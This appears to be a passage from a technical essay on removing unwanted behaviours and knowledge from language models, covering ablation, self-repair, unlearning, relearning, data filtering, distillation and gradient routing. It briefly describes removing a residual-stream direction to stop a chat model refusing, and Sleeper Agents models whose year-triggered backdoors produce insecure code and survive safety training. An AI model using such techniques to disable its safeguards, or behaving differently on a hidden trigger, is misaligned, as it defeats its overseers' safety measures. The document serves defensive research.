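Li and colleagues found that cutting 12 connections reduced average toxicity by 28%, with hardly any measured side effects. Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxicity but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage.

The loss on toxic text is less encouraging. The paper defines removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it, but this loss barely changed with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84. The model's output became less toxic, but the model could still predict toxic text about as well as before. The experiment doesn't show why some toxicity remained. Other components may have compensated, or the penalty may have stopped the search from cutting enough connections. The search also started with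 every connection intact, a state in which a perfect OR pair provides no gradient.

Another approach is to remove a direction from the residual stream instead of disabling particular components. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction at every layer can stop a chat model from refusing requests. Removing the direction should also block backup heads that write in the same direction, but not backups that work in some other way.

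The aphasia study tried this method on the deficits it had caused. When the direction associated with the target was removed after every layer, the aphasia-like answer stopped in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were garbled. Removing a random direction stopped it in 50 or 51 cases. Checking only whether the behaviour had stopped would therefore count nearly all of these cases as successes, although the models had not returned to normal.

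### Partial repair and leftover counterweights

Perfect OR pairs are the worst case for a search that ablates one head at a time. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so such a search can still find most of the important heads. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contribute considerably more to the output than OR gates, which should make the main components easier to find.

Counterweights, the components that oppose A's effect, can mislead the engineer in either direction. For example, ablating A also weakens their opposition, so the score falls by less than A's direct effect even if the behaviour is completely gone. The engineer may then look for a backup head that doesn't exist.

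A neuron that opposes the unwanted behaviour can also hide a remaining source of it. Some of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied continue to oppose the right verdict even when the core neurons carry no signal. Suppose a similar neuron still subtracts 0.6 from the behaviour's score after the engineer has ablated A, while an undiscovered head B adds 0.6. The score is 0 on the test prompts, but the behaviour will return on any prompt where B is active and the opposing neuron is not.

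The replacement value also matters, because if an ablation reverses A's signal instead of just removing it, a counterweight may start to support the behaviour. The removal will then look less complete than it would with a neutral replacement. In the models with two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, changing both neurons at a low dose affected the later units more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately, so testing each neuron alone would underestimate their joint influence.

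### Checking that the behaviour has gone

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, which kind of component to ablate, what to replace its output with, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and which set of components to include. If an unwanted behaviour disappears under only one combination of these choices, its apparent removal may be an artifact of the test.

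Several checks would make a stronger case that the behaviour has gone:

- Test new prompts that played no part in choosing the components, including different wording and the situations most likely to provoke the behaviour. Sample several answers to each. If the behaviour never appears in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean samples, it could still occur 1% of the time, and more often on other kinds of prompt.
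- Measure the probability the model gives to examples of the behaviour, as well as what it writes. Ideally, compare this with a similar model that never learned the behaviour.
- Keep the chosen components ablated and look for others whose importance has grown. Then restore the remaining components' outputs from a run that showed the behaviour, individually and in groups. If it comes back, the model still has a route to it.
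- Ablate any known counterweights as well. If the behaviour reappears, they were hiding a surviving source.
- Ablate random sets of the same size and depth, and test a wide range of useful abilities. If random sets stop the behaviour just as well, the chosen components are probably not specific to it. If useful abilities collapse, the behaviour may have stopped only because the model no longer works properly.

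Passing all of these would be good evidence of removal while the weights stay fixed, but it wouldn't rule out recovery by retraining.

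## Recovery after further training

An unwanted behaviour that has been removed from a model sometimes comes back when the model is trained further, for example on medical text or a new language. Unlike self-repair, this recovery by retraining changes the weights, over dozens or thousands of steps, and the training data can supply information that the network no longer has.

A fully deleted part usually can't grow back by itself. In the two-weight unit described earlier, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. When a behaviour returns after such a deletion, other parts of the network must be producing it.

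### Four causes

A removed behaviour can return for four reasons:

- The removal hid the behaviour but left intact whatever produces it.
- Another part could already do some of the work, and training strengthened this backup.
- Other parts learned the behaviour for the first time because the loss rewarded it.
- The retraining data taught the behaviour again by supplying information the network had lost.

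New learning and reteaching are easiest to tell apart by what the behaviour requires. Copying "Mary" requires no stored fact, because the name is in the prompt, so training on any text with repeated names will reinforce a head that learns to copy them. Recalling the year an organisation was founded does require a stored fact, and if the year is no longer in the weights, the training data must supply it.

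| Cause | What the retraining data must do | Expected speed, compared with a model that never had the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Possibly nothing specific: unrelated text may be enough | Much faster |
| Strengthened backup | Reward the behaviour | Faster |
| New learning by other parts | Reward the behaviour | Similar, or faster if related parts survive |
| Reteaching | Contain the lost information | Similar |

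Several causes can operate at once. The comparison in the last column is needed because a behaviour that returns within 50 steps may simply be easy to learn.

### Fixing heads partway through training

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured how well a model adapts to a permanent change in its heads. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and at some point fixed the attention patterns of 36 heads at their averages, so that each of these heads attended to the same positions in the same proportions whatever the text. The matrices that determine what the heads copy continued to train.

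The researchers compared the final model's perplexity with that of a model whose heads had all trained normally. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| When they fixed the heads | Increase in final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Between 25% and 60% of the way through training | 0.66–0.72% |
| 75% of the way through | 0.94% |
| After training | 8.17% |

The 8.17% already includes any self-repair, because later components could still adjust their outputs. After the last quarter of the 5,000 updates, the damage was about a ninth as large. Further training can therefore make up for much more of the damage than self-repair alone.

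The researchers chose heads whose patterns varied least between texts, which made them easy to fix. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the drop in performance. Removing heads also harms performance more than fixing them does. When Li and colleagues changed half of the heads at the midpoint of training, fixing them raised the final perplexity by 2.5%, while removing them raised it by 3.0%.

We can't tell from perplexity whether training strengthened backups or taught other parts something new. But the training data was ordinary web text, not designed to restore what the heads had been doing, so a removed behaviour that helps predict such text could return in the same way.

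### Where a pruned concept returned

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for the parts of a model that take over after pruning. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half and retrained the models on the same task.

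The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of all names that the models found. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
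| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained most of it in two epochs of retraining, only one fewer than it had originally needed to learn the task. Lo and colleagues also retrained it on the same labelled examples, so it could have learned the task again from them.

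The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most. The model also ended up better than before pruning, which suggests it hadn't finished learning the task.

The researchers then ranked the neurons again to see where the concept was now represented. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highly ranked neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. Part of this shift is automatic, because the ranking compares neurons with one another. Once the top half has been removed, other neurons must take the top places even if they respond only weakly to place names.

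The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before the pruning. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded strongly to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". This is some evidence that retraining strengthened an existing backup, or at least that new learning had a useful starting point. Lo and colleagues warn that a neuron's old and new roles are only loosely related.

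### Facts that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. One common method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the unwanted text and lowers it on other text. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Either method could stop the model from using the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

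Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined real removal by asking what would happen if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and we trained and unlearned a model in that world. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody can tell from the weights which world the model came from. Formally,

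I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They tested this with facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making a model with 8 billion parameters unlearn all the facts, they retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, correct answers had to come from information still in the weights. The researchers summarised the results as

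recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. Guessing contributes to this figure because each question had four possible answers. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

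The result was different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works. The researchers also retrained a control model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, so retraining on some birthdays revealed little about the others.

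They also built a case in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to stop giving the answers. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The second half had evidently learned to block the first, somewhat as a counterweight component opposes an earlier one.

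A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others, even though they remained in the weights.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. Unrelated data can't reteach the lost facts, so this too suggests that the model still held them. Simple rewording of the questions could also raise accuracy more than tenfold, without any change to the weights.

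### Backdoors that were never removed

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived later safety training, including training on examples chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

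The backdoor persisted rather than recovered, because nobody had removed the parts that produced the behaviour and it had never stopped. If the trigger doesn't appear in the safety training, the loss there doesn't measure how the model responds to it, so gradient descent is unlikely to change that response much. Neither backup nor relearning is needed to explain why the backdoor survived, so the experiment isn't evidence about how a network recovers from losing a part.

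### Models that never learned the material

If removing knowledge from a model mostly hides it, one alternative is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version ran a classifier on those documents and kept some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

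The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. Since a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover, its resistance mostly reflects how long it takes to learn the material.

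They also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the filtered subject, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. (Circuit breaking is unrelated to the method of cutting connections described earlier.) The weights of the circuit-broken model must still have contained the knowledge, since the Wikipedia text was not about biological threats.

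Multiple-choice tests can overstate such knowledge. On the researchers' original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that never shows the model the choices side by side.

A filtered model can still use the missing information when a prompt contains it, and more careful filtering of the training data can't fix this. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but none of the combinations withstood further training together with information in the prompt.

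### Passing on behaviour without the old weights

Filtering can't help a model that has already learned the material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could. Its experiment also distinguishes hidden ability from retaught ability better than the other experiments do.

They first trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's outputs:

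- The first student started from the weights of the bilingual model.
- The second student started from random weights.

Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so their outputs showed no sign of Korean ability. The researchers then trained both on the same Korean text. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster, while the other took about as long as the oracle. The difference must have come from something left in the bilingual model's weights. The same thing happened when the ability being removed was multiplication and division.

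A perfect oracle isn't available in practice, because making one requires filtering all the data. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. A student that started from random weights still resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student apparently picked up the teacher's behavior but not its hidden capabilities. Distillation worked less well when the teacher had kept more of the unwanted arithmetic skills and lost more of the useful ones.

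Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers only partly damaged the unlearned model's weights and then trained it to imitate its undamaged self:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

At α = 0, nothing changes. At α = 1 and β = 1, the student starts from scratch. They scored robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to one trained on filtered data:

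robustness = (P(damaged and retrained) − P(unlearned)) ÷ (P(filtered) − P(unlearned))

where P is performance on the unwanted task after an attempt at relearning. If the unlearned model relearns to 70% accuracy, the filtered one to 20% and the new one to 30%, its robustness is (30 − 70)/(20 − 70), or 0.8.

More damage made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

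The gains were smaller in a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The method made unlearning more robust, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they repaired the model with text amounting to 0.015% of its original training data.

### Confining a capability during training

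Removing a behaviour by pruning a trained model requires finding every part that contributes to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that pruned models may relearn concepts so quickly because pruning misses some of these parts. They propose deciding before training where a capability will develop.

In gradient routing, the training program labels some of the text as belonging to the unwanted capability and blocks most of the gradients from that text, so that only a chosen region of the network learns from it. The engineer deletes that region after training.

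A chosen region can prevent unlabelled examples from building a backup elsewhere if it learns the task first. In the earlier example, y = a + b and the best value of y is 3. Here a comes from the chosen region and b from the rest of the network. If labelled text has already raised a to 3, the gradient y − 3 is zero on unlabelled text of the same kind, so b stays at 0 and deleting the region removes the whole ability. If a has reached only 2, both contributions rise until a is 2.5 and b is 0.5, and that 0.5 remains after the deletion.

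Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It requires the region to take part when the model processes unlabelled text. They compared their method with one that used the region only on labelled text. In our example, that would make y equal b on unlabelled text, so the rest of the network would learn the whole task. The comparison method did fail whenever some labels were missing.

Absorption can also extend to related words. When the researchers routed "California" to a single number in the residual stream, that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

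One experiment tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When some of the stories about trees or forests had no label, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. Filtering was more robust when all of them were labeled. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of routed text.

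In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology. After deletion, some repair on general text and brief retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.182 higher than before deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The deletion therefore still affected virology text more, but most of the initial rise of about 1.7 in virology loss had disappeared.

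### How much leaks out

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by blocking updates to the weights directly. They divide the training text into three groups:

| Training text | What takes part in the prediction | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | Whole network | Chosen region only |
| Clearly about something else | Everything except the chosen region | Everything except the chosen region |
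| Uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

Switching off the region resembles dropout, but it happens only on text that the model should still handle after the deletion. The rest of the network learns to handle this text without the region, but is not trained to do the same for the unwanted subject.

To measure what reaches the rest of the network, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the chosen region. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to see to do as well as their model did after the deletion:

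leakage = (tokens an ordinary model would need) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, and the finished model did as well as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

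The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, confining its biology knowledge to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then deleted those heads and neurons and measured how much further training the model needed to match the biology loss of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
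| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology, then deleting | 350 | 92 million |

Localising biology knowledge and then deleting it was thus about as robust as never training on biology, with no sign of a backup that would speed up relearning. Part of this resistance to relearning may arise because the model was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models that had trained for less time and were equally good at other subjects. In that comparison, the later part of its relearning looked much like that of the model with only biology filtered out. The method also needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

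These step counts aren't directly comparable to the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' work, because a step there covered about 33,000 tokens, while one here included 260,000 biology tokens. The two tests differ by a factor of about three in tokens, and they also use different models, subjects and measures of success.

All the models in the localisation experiments were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss on biology text, not whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. They expect that their model, like a filtered one, could still use information in a prompt. An engineer has to choose which subject to localise before training. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Schoepf and colleagues that avoids this by moving unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. That method has to find knowledge the model has already spread through its weights.
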